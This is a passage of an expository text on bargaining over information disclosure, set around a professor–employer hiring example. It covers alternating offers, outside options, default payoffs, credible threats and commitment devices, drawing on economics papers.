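With an even number of rounds, the side that goes second also makes the last possible offer. Making the last offer is worth more than making the first, so the first-proposer advantage becomes a disadvantage. The professor gets 0.438 by going second and 0.367 by going first, and the employer gets 0.300 by going second and 0.229 by going first.

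The cap also changes the effect of a lower breakdown risk. Without a cap, raising δ brings the professor's offer closer to full disclosure, which the employer proposes at any δ. If the professor makes the tenth and last offer, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 moves the employer's opening offer from η = 0.157 to η = 0.452. The higher δ makes the tenth round more likely to arrive if both sides keep refusing, so the professor can wait for it more safely. The same effect appears in Osborne's two-round game, where the last proposer gets everything if neither side loses anything by waiting.

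Binmore and colleagues explain that when the unlimited game has a single equilibrium outcome, the outcome of the capped game approaches it as the cap increases. At δ = 0.9, a cap of 30 rounds is long enough for the employer to propose full disclosure in the first round and have it accepted.

Lin and colleagues predict that the last proposer will get 1/3 when the roles alternate. That is the exact solution only without a cap and as δ approaches 1. Under the rules they gave the players, a professor who opens should get 0.367, which is close to 1/3, and an employer who opens should get 0.229, which is well below it.

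### A second version of the example

With the hiring numbers, it is hard to tell why two bargainers agreed on full disclosure (η = 0), because several explanations fit. Full disclosure is the employer's favourite rule, it gives both sides the same payoff, alternating offers lead to it when breakdown is unlikely, and it is the honest thing to do.

Changing one number separates several of them. Suppose a strong hire is worth 1.5 to the employer instead of 1, and everything else stays the same. Hiring everybody would now give the employer 1/3 × 1.5 − 2/3 = −1/6 per candidate, so its default is still to hire nobody. It follows a "strong" report if (1.5 − 2η)/3 is at least 0, which allows misreport rates up to 0.75. The payoffs per candidate are

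- professor: (1 + 2η)/3
- employer: (1.5 − 2η)/3

The two sides' payoffs add up to 5/6 at every rate from 0 to 0.75, so an equal split gives each side 5/12, or about 0.417. Full disclosure gives the employer 0.5, so the employer can now ask for more than half of the total.

At δ = 0.9 the limit at full disclosure therefore no longer gets in the way, and Rubinstein's formula applies directly. The proposer gets (5/6)/1.9 = 0.439 and the responder gets 0.395. If the professor proposes, the rate that gives these payoffs is 0.158. If the employer proposes, it is 0.092. Both rates approach 0.125 as δ approaches 1. (Below δ = 2/3 the proposer's share would exceed 0.5, and the employer would again have to settle for full disclosure.)

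| What determines the deal | η in the first version | η in the second version |
|---|---|---|
| Professor makes the only offer | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Alternating offers, professor proposes, δ = 0.9 | 0.050 | 0.158 |
| Alternating offers, δ close to 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Equal payoffs | 0 | 0.125 |
| Alternating offers, employer proposes, δ = 0.9 | 0 | 0.092 |
| Employer makes the only offer | 0 | 0 |
| Complete honesty | 0 | 0 |

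In the second version, bargainers who agreed on full disclosure would not be following the alternating-offer solution. They might value honesty for its own sake, or the employer might have all the bargaining power. A rate near 0.125 would suggest bargaining between equals or a preference for equal payoffs.

An experimenter could separate those two explanations by lowering the continuation probability δ. At δ = 0.7, the professor should propose 0.235 and the employer 0.015, whereas players who only want equal payoffs should propose 0.125 in either role at any δ.

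Such an experiment would need a much later cap than ten rounds. With ten rounds and δ = 0.9, the opening offer in the second version would be 0.122 if the professor made it and 0.321 if the employer did, so the employer would propose the less honest rule. The cap now also affects the professor's offer, because full disclosure no longer keeps the employer's demands the same in every round. With a cap of 50 rounds, the offers would be 0.157 and 0.095, close to the solution without a cap.

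## How does the choice of default change the deal?

A better default can improve a side's deal a lot or not at all, depending on how that side would get the default payoff. In most of the calculations so far, failing to agree was worth 0 to both sides. Now suppose the university's alumni network can place one candidate in five if the professor and the employer make no deal. This is worth 0.2 per candidate to the professor and nothing to the employer.

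### Three kinds of default

The professor might receive the 0.2 in any of these ways:

- as a breakdown payoff, which arrives only if the talks stop by chance
- as an interim payoff, which arrives in every round while the talks continue and ends when there is a deal, like a union's income during a strike
- as an outside option, which the professor can take by choosing to leave the talks

The default in Lin and colleagues' protocol is a breakdown payoff, because hiring starts only after the talks end and neither side can walk out early.

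Economists often use the Nash bargaining solution to predict a deal. This solution is the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If the two payoffs always add up to the same total, it splits the gains equally, so the prediction depends on which payoffs are chosen as the disagreement point. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, showed that the outcome of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to agree, from either impatience or a risk of breakdown, becomes negligible.

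In their later survey, Binmore and colleagues place the disagreement point at what each side would get if both refused every offer and nobody left. If the risk of breakdown is the main pressure to agree, this is the breakdown payoff. If impatience is the main pressure, it is whatever the players receive during the impasse. When both matter and the players receive nothing during the impasse, a breakdown payoff b counts as b × λ/(λ + ρ), where λ is the rate at which talks break down and ρ is the rate at which the player discounts the future. With equal rates, the professor's 0.2 would count as 0.1. An outside option doesn't belong in the disagreement point, although Binmore and colleagues note that models of wage negotiations commonly include it.

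The second version of the hiring example, in which a strong hire is worth 1.5 to the employer, shows how much this matters. The two payoffs add up to 5/6, δ is again 0.9, and there is no limit on rounds. If a breakdown gives the professor 0.2, then refusing an offer is worth

0.9 × (payoff in the next round) + 0.1 × 0.2

Only the professor's gain above 0.2 is now at risk, so the two sides in effect divide 5/6 − 0.2 = 0.633. The proposer gets 1/1.9 of this, or 0.333, and the responder gets 0.300. With the 0.2 added, the professor's total payoff is 0.533 as proposer and 0.500 as responder. The corresponding misreport rates are 0.30 and 0.25, up from 0.158 and 0.092 without the alumni network.

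The gain from proposing also shrinks, from 0.044 to 0.033 per candidate, because there is less to divide. Banks and Duggan (2003), in *A Bargaining Model of Legislative Policy-making*, similarly found that when legislators divide spending by majority vote, the proposer gains less if the existing policy already gives them something.

Their model uses interim payoffs. The legislators live under the existing policy q until they pass a new policy x, and if that happens in round t, a legislator's payoff is

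(1 − δᵗ⁻¹) · u(q) + δᵗ⁻¹ · u(x)

where δ is now a discount factor. Suppose the professor and the employer face no risk of breakdown but are impatient, with δ = 0.9, and the alumni network places one candidate in five in each round until they agree. Refusing an offer is again worth 0.9 times the next round's payoff plus 0.1 × 0.2. The equations are the same as with a breakdown payoff, so the misreport rates are again 0.30 and 0.25.

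### An outside option that nobody would take

Now suppose the network helps only if the professor walks out. After refusing an offer, the professor can leave and take 0.2, but if the talks break down by chance, both sides get 0. A professor who refuses and stays can expect 0.9 × 0.439 = 0.395, which is more than 0.2, so the employer can ignore a threat to leave unless it accepts more misreporting. The misreport rates stay at 0.158 and 0.092.

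An outside option of 0.5 does change the deal, because the professor would rather leave than settle for 0.395. The employer has to offer exactly 0.5, with η = 0.25, and keeps 0.333. If the professor proposes, the employer can expect 0.9 × 0.333 = 0.300 by refusing, so the professor offers that and gets 0.533, with η = 0.30. These are the same rates as with a breakdown payoff of 0.2.

| What the professor can get without a deal | η if the professor proposes | η if the employer proposes |
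|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.158 | 0.092 |
| 0.2 if the talks break down | 0.300 | 0.250 |
| 0.2 by leaving | 0.158 | 0.092 |
| 0.5 if the talks break down | 0.513 | 0.487 |
| 0.5 by leaving | 0.300 | 0.250 |

Under the outside option principle, an option affects the deal only if it is worth more than its holder would get by continuing to bargain. Shaked and Sutton used this idea to analyze a firm that can switch between workers. A breakdown payoff, by contrast, always strengthens its holder's position, because even a small one makes refusing an offer less risky.

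Good outside options for both sides can also make a deal impossible. If the professor could get 0.5 by leaving and the employer 0.4, a deal would have to give them at least 0.9 in total, but the most they can share is 0.833.

The principle depends on when a player may leave. In the calculations above, the professor can leave only after refusing an offer, so the employer always has a chance to keep the professor in the talks. The survey by Binmore and colleagues describes a model by Shaked in which a player can leave after the other side refuses their offer, as in a market where traders make quick deals by telephone. The proposer can then threaten to leave if the offer is refused. The other player believes this threat in some of the model's equilibria but not in others.

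If the professor's outside option is large enough, the threat to leave is always believable. Suppose the professor can get 0.7 elsewhere and may leave as soon as the employer refuses. The employer never has to offer more than 0.9 × 5/6 = 0.75 in the next round, so the professor can expect at most 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675 by staying. The professor would therefore leave, so the employer accepts even η = 0.75, which gives the professor everything. If the professor could leave only after refusing an offer, the professor would propose η = 0.57 with the same outside option.

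### How people use outside options

*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle against the conventional method, which puts outside options in the disagreement point and splits the remaining gains. The two methods' predictions can differ widely. In the second version of the hiring example, with δ close to 1, an outside option of 0.2 for the professor gives η = 0.275 under the conventional method and 0.125 under the principle. An option of 0.5 gives 0.50 and 0.25, respectively. In the experiment, the principle's prediction that outside options don't matter unless a bargainer would use them performed well compared with the conventional one.

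People may still lose deals that the theory expects them to make. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities* (Binmore, Prouix and colleagues, 1995), one player claimed a share of a sum while the other simultaneously either claimed a share or opted out for a fixed payment. If the second player opted out, the first got nothing. If the claims exceeded the total, both got nothing. Otherwise, each player got their claim plus half of what remained. The second players usually stayed in when the opt-out payment was small, but often left when it was larger. The paper's explanation is that people learn by trial and error to demand a large share more effectively than they learn to leave enough for the other side. In the hiring example, an employer that had learned to demand full disclosure might lose a professor who had a good alternative.

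In *Opting Out*, Sloof (2005) tested whether it matters who can leave after a rejection. In theory, first proposers should get significantly more when both sides can leave than when only responders can. The results matched this prediction after Sloof accounted for the many participants who disliked unequal outcomes.

### Defaults that leave nothing to agree on

Suppose the law required the professor to disclose everything if the talks failed. In the first version of the hiring example, this default would give each side 1/3. Any misreporting would give the employer less, so it would refuse every offer except full disclosure, even if the professor made the only offer.

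Both sides can still gain from a deal when the default reveals only part of the truth. Suppose the law instead required the professor to reveal the truth about a randomly chosen half of the candidates. The employer would hire only the strong candidates in that half, so each side would get 1/6. Both would prefer full disclosure. With alternating offers and δ = 0.9, the employer would propose full disclosure and the professor would propose η = 0.025, half the rate the professor would propose if the default were no information.

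A default of ignoring the reports can also rule out a deal. If 60% of the candidates were strong, the employer would hire everyone without any information, earning 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per candidate, and the professor would already get the maximum payoff of 1. Full disclosure would raise the employer's payoff to 0.6 but reduce the professor's to 0.6, so the professor would refuse it and the employer would gain nothing from the right to propose.

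Better candidates can therefore make the employer worse off. If 49% of candidates are strong, the employer hires nobody by default, so the professor needs a deal. With alternating offers and δ = 0.9, the employer then gets 0.49 if it proposes and 0.441 if the professor does. If 51% are strong, the employer hires everyone by default and gets 0.02.

A payment could make some of these deals possible, but only if disclosure increases the two sides' total payoff. In the example with 60% strong candidates, disclosure only moves 0.4 from the professor to the employer, and a payment could at best move it back. Suppose instead that the employer gained 2 from a strong hire and lost 2 from a weak one. It would still hire everyone by default and earn 0.4. Full disclosure would raise the employer's payoff by 0.8, to 1.2, and lower the professor's by 0.4. A payment of 0.6 from the employer would then leave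 both better off, but the protocol lets them bargain only over reporting rules.

Banks and Duggan prove a general result of this kind for talks in which the default continues from round to round. They consider stationary strategies, in which legislators don't change their behaviour in response to past rounds. If every legislator has to agree and no other policy would be better for some without being worse for others, the default is the only possible outcome. Either the legislators never reach an agreement, or they formally adopt the default.

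### When several senders must agree

The default can be more complicated if several parties have to agree on what to tell someone else. In *Information agreements*, Aköz and Samsonov (2025) study a group of agents who must unanimously choose a disclosure rule for a receiver. If any agent vetoes the rule, a fixed default takes effect, which may give the receiver all, some or none of the information. The receiver doesn't bargain and only reacts to the rule and the report. The model leaves out the order of offers and focuses on whether any agreement would make every agent strictly better off.

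One example is an election with a Left, a Centrist and a Right party. The voter wants the best party to win and initially gives the Centrists an 80% chance of being the best and each of the others 10%. The Left party gets 3 if it wins, 1 if the Centrists win and 0 if the Right party wins. The Right party's payoffs mirror these. Left and Right can run a joint campaign, but if they fail to agree, all three parties campaign against each other and the voter learns which party is best. This default gives Left and Right an expected payoff of 3 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.8 = 1.1 each.

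They can do better by hiring a respected expert who commits to an endorsement rule. If Left or Right is the best party, the expert endorses it. If the Centrists are best, the expert endorses them with probability 6/8 and each of the other two with probability 1/8. After an endorsement of Left, the voter thinks there is a

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8 × 1/8) = 0.5

chance that Left is the best party, which is just enough to win the vote. Left and Right now each win with probability 0.2 and the Centrists with probability 0.6. The payoff to Left and Right is 3 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.2 each.

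This agreement makes the voter worse off. Under the default, the voter always picks the best party. Under the endorsement rule, the voter picks it only 80% of the time, no more often than if they voted Centrist without any information. A voter who took part in the negotiations could object, as the employer can in the hiring example.

Aköz and Samsonov's main theorem applies when agents care only about what the receiver does, not about the state of the world, and the receiver has a single best action after every report under the default. A beneficial agreement then exists exactly when some lottery over the receiver's beliefs would give every agent more than the default. The beliefs in this lottery don't have to average to the prior, although those produced by a real disclosure rule do. In the election, a lottery that made each party win a third of the time would give Left and Right 1.33 each.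 No disclosure rule can produce this lottery, because the voter starts out favouring the Centrists too strongly, but by the theorem it still shows that a beneficial agreement exists.

Small changes in belief don't change the receiver's action when one action is clearly best. Suppose the parties start from full disclosure but have the expert endorse Left in 1% of the cases in which the Centrists are best, and Right in another 1%. A voter who hears "Left" is then 93% sure that Left is best, instead of certain, and still votes Left. The change raises each party's payoff from 1.1 to 1.108. More generally, the agents can stay close to the default most of the time and use small shifts in belief to get the outcomes they prefer more often.

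The theorem also has an equivalent condition that can show when no agreement is possible. A beneficial agreement exists only if, for every set of non-negative weights yᵢ that are not all zero, there is some belief μ for which

Σᵢ yᵢ · [uᵢ(a(μ)) − dᵢ] > 0

where a(μ) is the receiver's action at that belief, uᵢ is agent i's payoff and dᵢ is its default payoff. If some set of weights makes this sum zero or negative at every belief, the agents have nothing to agree on. A simple case is two agents with exactly opposed interests, since equal weights make every gain cancel out a loss.

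The Centrists could block the election agreement if they had a veto. Suppose they get 1 for winning and 0 otherwise. The three parties' payoffs then add up to 3 whoever wins, so with equal weights no outcome is better than the default. The same reasoning applies to a winner-takes-all contest, where each of the receiver's actions benefits only one agent. Aköz and Samsonov find that if every agent in such a contest has a veto, no agreement can improve on full disclosure, because making one agent more likely to win always makes another less likely to win.

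The theorem does not apply to the professor and the employer because it requires agents who care only about actions, and the employer also cares whether a candidate is strong. In the first version, with full disclosure as the default, each side would get 1 if it were certain that a candidate was strong, but gets only 1/3 on average under the default. The theorem's test would therefore suggest that a better deal exists, which is wrong because no reporting rule can make every candidate strong.

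Aköz and Samsonov give an example closer to the hiring problem. A sales platform and a regulator negotiate over what the platform may tell a seller about buyers. The platform wants high revenue, and the regulator wants buyers to benefit. Suppose 40% of buyers would pay 2 and the rest would pay 1. Without information, the seller charges 1 and everyone buys, so any change that helped the platform would hurt buyers. If instead 60% would pay 2, the seller charges 2 and loses the other buyers. Telling the seller how much each buyer can pay would then let it also sell to those buyers at a price of 1. The platform would earn more, and the regulator would approve because buyers in this model get some benefit from a purchase even when they pay the most they can. As in the hiring example, whether there is anything to negotiate depends on what the receiver does without information.

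### Defaults the other side can't see

In all of these examples, the employer knows the professor's default payoff. Suppose instead that only the professor knows whether the alumni network can place half of the candidates, which gives the professor a payoff of 0.5, or none. The professor wants to claim the better alternative in either case, so the employer learns nothing from the claim alone.

In the second version of the hiring example, suppose the employer makes a single binding demand. It can demand η = 0.25, which the professor will agree to with or without an alternative and which gives the employer 0.333. Or it can demand full disclosure, which gives the employer 0.5 if the professor has no alternative and nothing otherwise. The employer should demand full disclosure if it thinks the professor has no alternative with probability above 2/3. The professor's real default then affects the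 professor's payoff, but only because the talks sometimes fail.

van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, prove that this conflict is general. They study cases in which both players know that agreement is better than the default, but each knows only its own default payoff. If the possible agreements lie on a straight line, as in the hiring example, and every combination of default payoffs is possible, any procedure that always produces an efficient deal must give a player the same expected payoff whatever that player's default is worth. If a player could get a better deal by reporting a better default, players with poor defaults would report one too.

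In one of Van Damme and Lang's examples, two players must decide who gets an indivisible dollar, and each gets 25 cents if they disagree. If the players knew each other's attitudes to risk, the standard bargaining solutions would give the more risk-averse player a higher chance of getting the dollar. But if attitudes to risk are private and both players are known to prefer a coin flip to disagreement, any efficient procedure that treats the players symmetrically must result in the coin flip. Van Damme and Lang contrast this with the negotiation handbook *Getting to Yes*, which advises readers to improve their best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA, and says "The better your BATNA, the greater your power". In their model, a better alternative that the other side can't verify gives a player no extra power unless the players accept some risk of an inefficient outcome.

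An outside option can even hurt the player who has it if the other side has private information. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* models a seller who doesn't know how much a buyer values a good. Buyers with low valuations can reveal them by responding slowly. If the seller can end the talks and sell elsewhere, slow responses become less useful as a signal. Buyers with high valuations then can't always accept the seller's offer immediately, and the seller earns less.

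Chang, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Positive and Negative Selection in Bargaining*, tested a related prediction in the laboratory by giving the privately informed buyer an outside option. In theory, the option should help the seller because buyers with low valuations leave, so the seller can keep the price high for those who stay. Without the option, buyers with high valuations buy first and the seller has to lower the price for the rest. In the experiment, however, sellers earned more without the option.

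## Will the receiver really ignore useful information?

In a single encounter, the receiver has no reason to ignore useful information unless it is bound to. Most of the deals worked out so far rest on the assumption that the receiver will ignore it. Without that assumption, the professor can get the same result as in ordinary persuasion, even when the two sides take turns making offers.

Suppose the talks end just after the employer refuses a misreport rate of 0.4. If the professor's rule stays in force, the employer earns 1/15 per candidate by following the reports and nothing by ignoring them, as in the single-offer game. The employer had threatened to ignore the reports in order to get a better offer, but no better offer can come once the talks have ended.

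The employer's threat to ignore the reports is believable if the professor's rule lapses when the talks fail. Neither side is then bound by what it says, and the employer loses nothing by ignoring the reports. So the threat's credibility depends on whether the professor's last rule stays in force after the talks fail. A grading policy that the university has already published probably would, but an unsigned draft would not.

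In Lin and colleagues' protocol, the rule does stay in force after the talks end, but so does the employer's last declared policy, because a computer carries out both. The protocol's design therefore makes the employer's threat credible.

### What an unbound employer can get

This variant of the hiring example keeps the first version's δ = 0.9 and unlimited rounds, but makes one change. If the talks break down, the professor's last reporting rule stands and the employer is free to use it.

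Let S be the most that the employer can expect in any equilibrium when it is about to propose.

1. When the professor proposes, the employer accepts any offer worth more than S. Refusing would bring it the same offer if the talks stopped, and at most S if they went on. The professor therefore never has to give up more than S.
2. When the employer proposes, the professor can answer any demand by committing to η = 1/2. If the talks stop, this rule stands and the professor gets the whole 2/3. If they go on, which has a probability of 0.9, the professor gives up at most S in the next round. The employer can therefore expect at most 0.9S.

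S can't be larger than 0.9S, so it must be 0. The professor therefore gets 2/3 and the employer gets 0, whoever makes the first offer. The same argument works for any risk of breakdown.

| What happens if the talks stop | η if the professor proposes | η if the employer proposes | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The employer must ignore the reports | 0.05 | 0 | 0.300 or 0.333 |
| The professor's rule lapses | 0.05 | 0 | 0.300 or 0.333 |
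| The professor's last rule stands and the employer may use it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

This result is worse for the employer than in the earlier variant, where the last offer became final. In that variant, the employer's demand for full disclosure could also remain available for the professor to accept after a breakdown, whereas here only a rule that the professor has chosen can remain.

As before, the employer must also stick to its demand within a round, because the professor can respond by proposing a different rule. A protocol that let the professor answer only yes or no would remove this problem.

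### A threat that is only half believable

Real employers are probably between these extremes. Suppose both sides know that if the talks stop, the employer will carry out its threat with probability q and otherwise use whatever rule the professor left behind.

With q = 1/2, let u be the employer's payoff when the professor proposes and E its payoff when it proposes itself. The two indifference conditions become

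- employer: u = 0.05u + 0.9E
- professor: 2/3 − E = 0.05 × 2/3 + 0.9 × (2/3 − u)

The 0.05 is the chance that the talks stop and the employer then gives in. Solving the equations gives u = 0.214 and E = 0.226. Repeating these steps for other values of q gives this table, in which full disclosure limits the employer's demand only at q = 1.

| Chance q that the employer carries out the threat | η if the professor proposes | η if the employer proposes | Employer's payoff if the professor opens |
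|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.000 |
| 0.25 | 0.304 | 0.299 | 0.130 |
| 0.5 | 0.179 | 0.161 | 0.214 |
| 0.75 | 0.091 | 0.057 | 0.273 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.300 |

An employer that carries out its threat to ignore useful information only half the time still gets about 70% of what a fully bound employer gets. If it is unlikely to carry out the threat, however, the threat gains it little.

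A value near one half may be plausible. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) studied promises and threats in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if neither does. When players could chat before every decision, they followed through on conditional cooperation in 98% of 423 cases. They carried out threats of punishment in only half of the 108 cases in which those threats were tested. The game involves no disclosure rules, so the figure is at best a rough guide to how an employer would behave.

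### Refusing now to get more later

Lin and colleagues compare a temporary refusal to tit-for-tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move. They acknowledge that the receiver can't gain by refusing if the professor always commits first and both sides know when the last meeting will be, for the same reason that extra rounds don't help a responder who never proposes.

Refusing an offer can gain the employer more than it loses if there is no known last meeting. Suppose the professor and the employer meet every hiring season, and each season has a 0.9 chance of being followed by another. The employer expects full disclosure each season and refuses any offer of less. If it ever gives in, the professor concludes that it always will and offers η = 1/2 from then on.

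If the professor offers η = 0.4, the employer can accept and get 1/15 now and nothing later, or refuse and get nothing now but return to full disclosure next season. Refusing is worth (0.9 + 0.81 + …)/3 = 3, so the employer refuses. A professor who expects this offers full disclosure every season. The employer's threat to refuse is credible for any offer as long as the chance of another season is at least one half.

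Repetition makes refusal believable, but it doesn't determine how much disclosure the employer should hold out for, because the same calculation supports many other deals. The employer could insist on η = 1/4 in the same way. It is also an equilibrium for the professor to always offer 1/2 and the employer to always accept it.

The two sides may also not go through with a refusal that hurts them both. Once the professor has offered 0.4, both would gain if the employer used the reports this season and they went back to full disclosure in the next. An employer who agrees to that each time has no threat left. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies this problem in repeated talk where the sender is the receiver's only source of information and commits to nothing. It considers equilibria in which the players never reach a point where both would prefer another continuation of the same equilibrium.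 In all of these, the receiver's payoff stays below its best subgame perfect equilibrium payoff by a margin that does not vanish. The theorem does not cover senders who commit to a rule, but it suggests that a long relationship alone may not get the employer full disclosure.

The argument from future meetings also fits the protocol only loosely. Hiring starts only after the talks, so the argument must justify the refusal that becomes final. It can do that only if the parties have a later relationship.

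### Refusals that follow from what the receiver believes

An employer that distrusts the reports doesn't need to force itself to ignore them. *Persuasion in the Long Run* (2025) models this distrust with one lasting sender and a series of receivers who each act once. Like the hiring example, the model has two states and two actions. The receivers may stop believing that the signals are informative and switch to another explanation of what they see. If they do, they ignore the signals. The sender therefore has to weigh what it gains from a rule today against the risk of losing the receivers' trust. A very patient sender can still do better in the long run with the ordinary persuasion rule than with any other, because no outcome under that rule makes the other explanation look more likely. So the risk of distrust doesn't necessarily make a sender more honest.

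Beliefs can also support a refusal when the sender has no commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender shows the receiver evidence, and the receiver expects a certain kind. If the receiver sees anything else, it adopts a pessimistic belief and takes a "punishing action" that is best given that belief. This is enough to give the uncommitted sender the full persuasion payoff in some equilibrium. In the hiring example, the punishing action would be to refuse the candidate, because the receiver would believe the candidate is weak.

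When the professor's rule is binding and publicly known, Bayes's rule fixes the employer's belief after every report. If η = 0.4, a candidate whom the professor calls strong has a 5/9 chance of being strong, whatever offer the employer had hoped for. Ignoring the professor's commitment is harder to justify when the commitment is better.

### Threats and promises by the sender

Computer scientists studying threats in repeated persuasion have mostly considered a sender who punishes the receiver, rather than the reverse. *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) considers a receiver who takes a series of actions, each of which can change the situation it faces next, such as a driver advised by a navigation app. At each step the sender learns something relevant to the payoffs and sends a signal, following a strategy it announced at the start.

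If the receiver cares only about the current step, a computer can find the sender's best strategy efficiently, in polynomial time. If the receiver looks ahead, even finding a strategy close to the best is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The problem is harder because advice at one step affects what the receiver wants to do at all the others.

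Gan and colleagues avoid the problem by having the sender threaten to stop informing the receiver permanently if it ever disobeys. They first work out the sender's best strategy against a receiver who plans ahead but assumes that the advice will end after the current step. They then prove that, with the threat added, a fully far-sighted receiver also does best by obeying. This guarantees the sender the payoff it would get from the less far-sighted receiver, though another strategy might give it more.

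In the paper's small example, the sender wants the receiver to pass through two situations and reach a third. Advice is valuable only in the first situation. Without advice, the receiver never sets out and the sender gets 0. With full information, a short-sighted receiver reaches the third situation and the sender gets 6, but a far-sighted one keeps going back for more advice and the sender gets only 4/3. Under the threat, the far-sighted receiver moves on as the short-sighted one did.

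*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) replaces part of this threat with promises. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of step-by-step decisions of this kind.) At each step, the sender recommends an action and promises the receiver a minimum future payoff. If the receiver gave up a good opportunity earlier, the promise is larger, and the sender has to honour it. The promise summarises everything relevant about the past, so the sender doesn't need a separate plan for every possible history.

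If the number of steps is fixed and the scheme can depend on the past, an algorithm can find a scheme that earns the sender at least the optimal payoff and leaves the receiver with at most a small gain ε from disobeying. Its running time is polynomial in 1/ε and the size of the problem. Schemes that depend only on the current situation can earn less, and finding a nearly optimal one is NP-hard. Lin and colleagues cite the hardness of long-term persuasion as a reason to study bargaining instead. Bernasconi and colleagues' result weakens that reason, because the hardness comes from ignoring the past, at least in problems with a fixed end.

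Lin and colleagues read these threats and promises as bargaining tactics. The comparison is fair up to a point, but in both models the sender makes all the commitments and the receiver only responds. Because the models show what a party can do once others believe its threats, they don't show that the sender would believe a threat from an uncommitted receiver.

The sender's threats must also be binding. *Information Compression in Dynamic Information Disclosure Games* (2024) gives an example with two stages, each with its own coin flip that only the sender sees. The sender wants the receiver to take certain actions in the first stage and threatens to reveal nothing in the second if the receiver refuses. Their interests agree in the second stage, so withholding the result would hurt both of them. The threat works if the sender commits to the whole plan in advance, and without the threat the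 receiver can't be persuaded to take those actions.

For the professor, such tactics would bring no gain over ordinary persuasion, because η = 1/2 already earns the whole 2/3.

### Ways to bind the receiver

By announcing an acceptance rule, such as the satisfaction check, the employer tells the professor what it wants but can still back down. A penalty would stop it from backing down. For example, the employer could arrange to forfeit an amount c per candidate to a third party if it follows reports from a rule that falls short of its announced demand.

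In a single round where the employer proposes, the size of the penalty, c, determines the deal. If the employer demands a rule worth more than c to it, the professor can commit instead to one worth just over c, and the employer then does best to incur the penalty and hire anyway. If it demands a rule worth exactly c, the professor gains nothing by tempting it to back down. A penalty of 1/6 therefore secures a misreport rate of 1/4, and full disclosure requires a penalty of 1/3, the full value of the deal to the employer.

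Contracts can also help motivate the professor to disclose. In *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026), the sender can't commit to a disclosure rule, and enforceable contracts provide the incentive to disclose instead.

A side gains more by binding itself first. In the one-round game, the employer gets 1/3 if it commits before the professor and 0 if it commits after. Su and Subramanian (2022), in *Order of Commitments in Bayesian Persuasion with Partial-informed Senders*, found a related effect between two senders who each know part of the truth. In their example, a company asks a university lab whether to use a patent and then asks a factory which manufacturing process to adopt. The lab always wants the patent used, and the factory always wants the advanced process. Both must submit test plans beforehand, and the lab always reports first, but the company can choose whose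 plan it receives first.

The order of the plans changes the outcome if the lab and the factory would like to cooperate in persuading the company in some states, and if committing first lets the factory make a credible threat that limits what the lab can usefully report. The company in this model never commits to anything. Only the logic of the result carries over to the professor and the employer, which is that committing first helps a party whose commitment narrows the other's choices.

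A more demanding device makes each side's commitment depend on the other's. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) study players who have private information and can prove it to others. Each player submits a device that inspects the other players' devices. It reveals the player's information only to those whose devices match the agreed plan, and helps punish the others.

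The main example is a dispute over territory. One country offers a split to another, which may be militarily strong or weak. If the first country thinks strength is unlikely, it offers too little, and a strong opponent goes to war. The strong country could let inspectors in, but they would also discover a weak point that the first country could then attack, so the ability to reveal its strength doesn't prevent the war. A device can prevent it by revealing whether the second country is strong only if the first has committed to a peaceful plan.

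DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome in which every player, whatever its private information, gets at least what it could secure while the others punished it. They also show how programs that read one another's code could approximate these devices, though they say current systems can't do this. For the professor and the employer, the devices would make the default credible, because withholding the reports is the punishment. But the devices could support either full disclosure or η = 1/2, so the professor and the employer would still have to agree on one.

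### When both sides try to commit

If the employer can bind itself, the professor probably can too. Suppose the professor is bound to offer nothing more honest than the obedience limit, and the employer is bound to accept only full disclosure. Then they cannot agree, and both get 0.

Each side may still try to bind itself. Suppose that in the second version of the example, where a strong hire is worth 1.5 to the employer, each side can make one free attempt with a one-half chance of success. If only one side succeeds, it gets its favourite rule. If neither does, they split the total of 5/6 equally. Each side then does better by trying, whatever the other does. But if both try, both succeed a quarter of the time, and then the deal is lost. The professor expects 0.396 and the employer 0.229, while each would have received 0.417 if neither had tried.

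Ellingsen and Miettinen studied such conflicts in 2008. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) summarises their finding that incompatible attempts to commit may be unavoidable when the parties can commit only before the talks and commitments are irreversible, easy to attempt and uncertain to succeed.

Miettinen and Perea change one of these conditions by letting every commitment expire at the end of the round. Before each offer, both players can bind themselves, at a small cost, to a minimum share for that round. The proposer has no reason to commit, since it can make the offer it wants. The responder commits to the largest share that the proposer would rather give than wait. The players then agree at once, but the responder now has the advantage. With many rounds and a negligible cost, Rubinstein's shares are reversed, so that at δ = 0.9 the proposer gets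 0.474 of the total and the responder 0.526. In the second version of the hiring example, the professor would propose a misreport rate of 0.092 and the employer 0.158, the reverse of the solution without these commitments.

In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2021), the two players announce demands at the same time instead of taking turns. If the demands are incompatible, each player can stick to its own or concede. A player who concedes loses k for every unit given up, in addition to the unit itself. If both stick, they try again in the next period with their payoffs discounted. Extreme demands can fail because a player who demands everything leaves the other with nothing to gain by conceding, which makes the other's position firmer.

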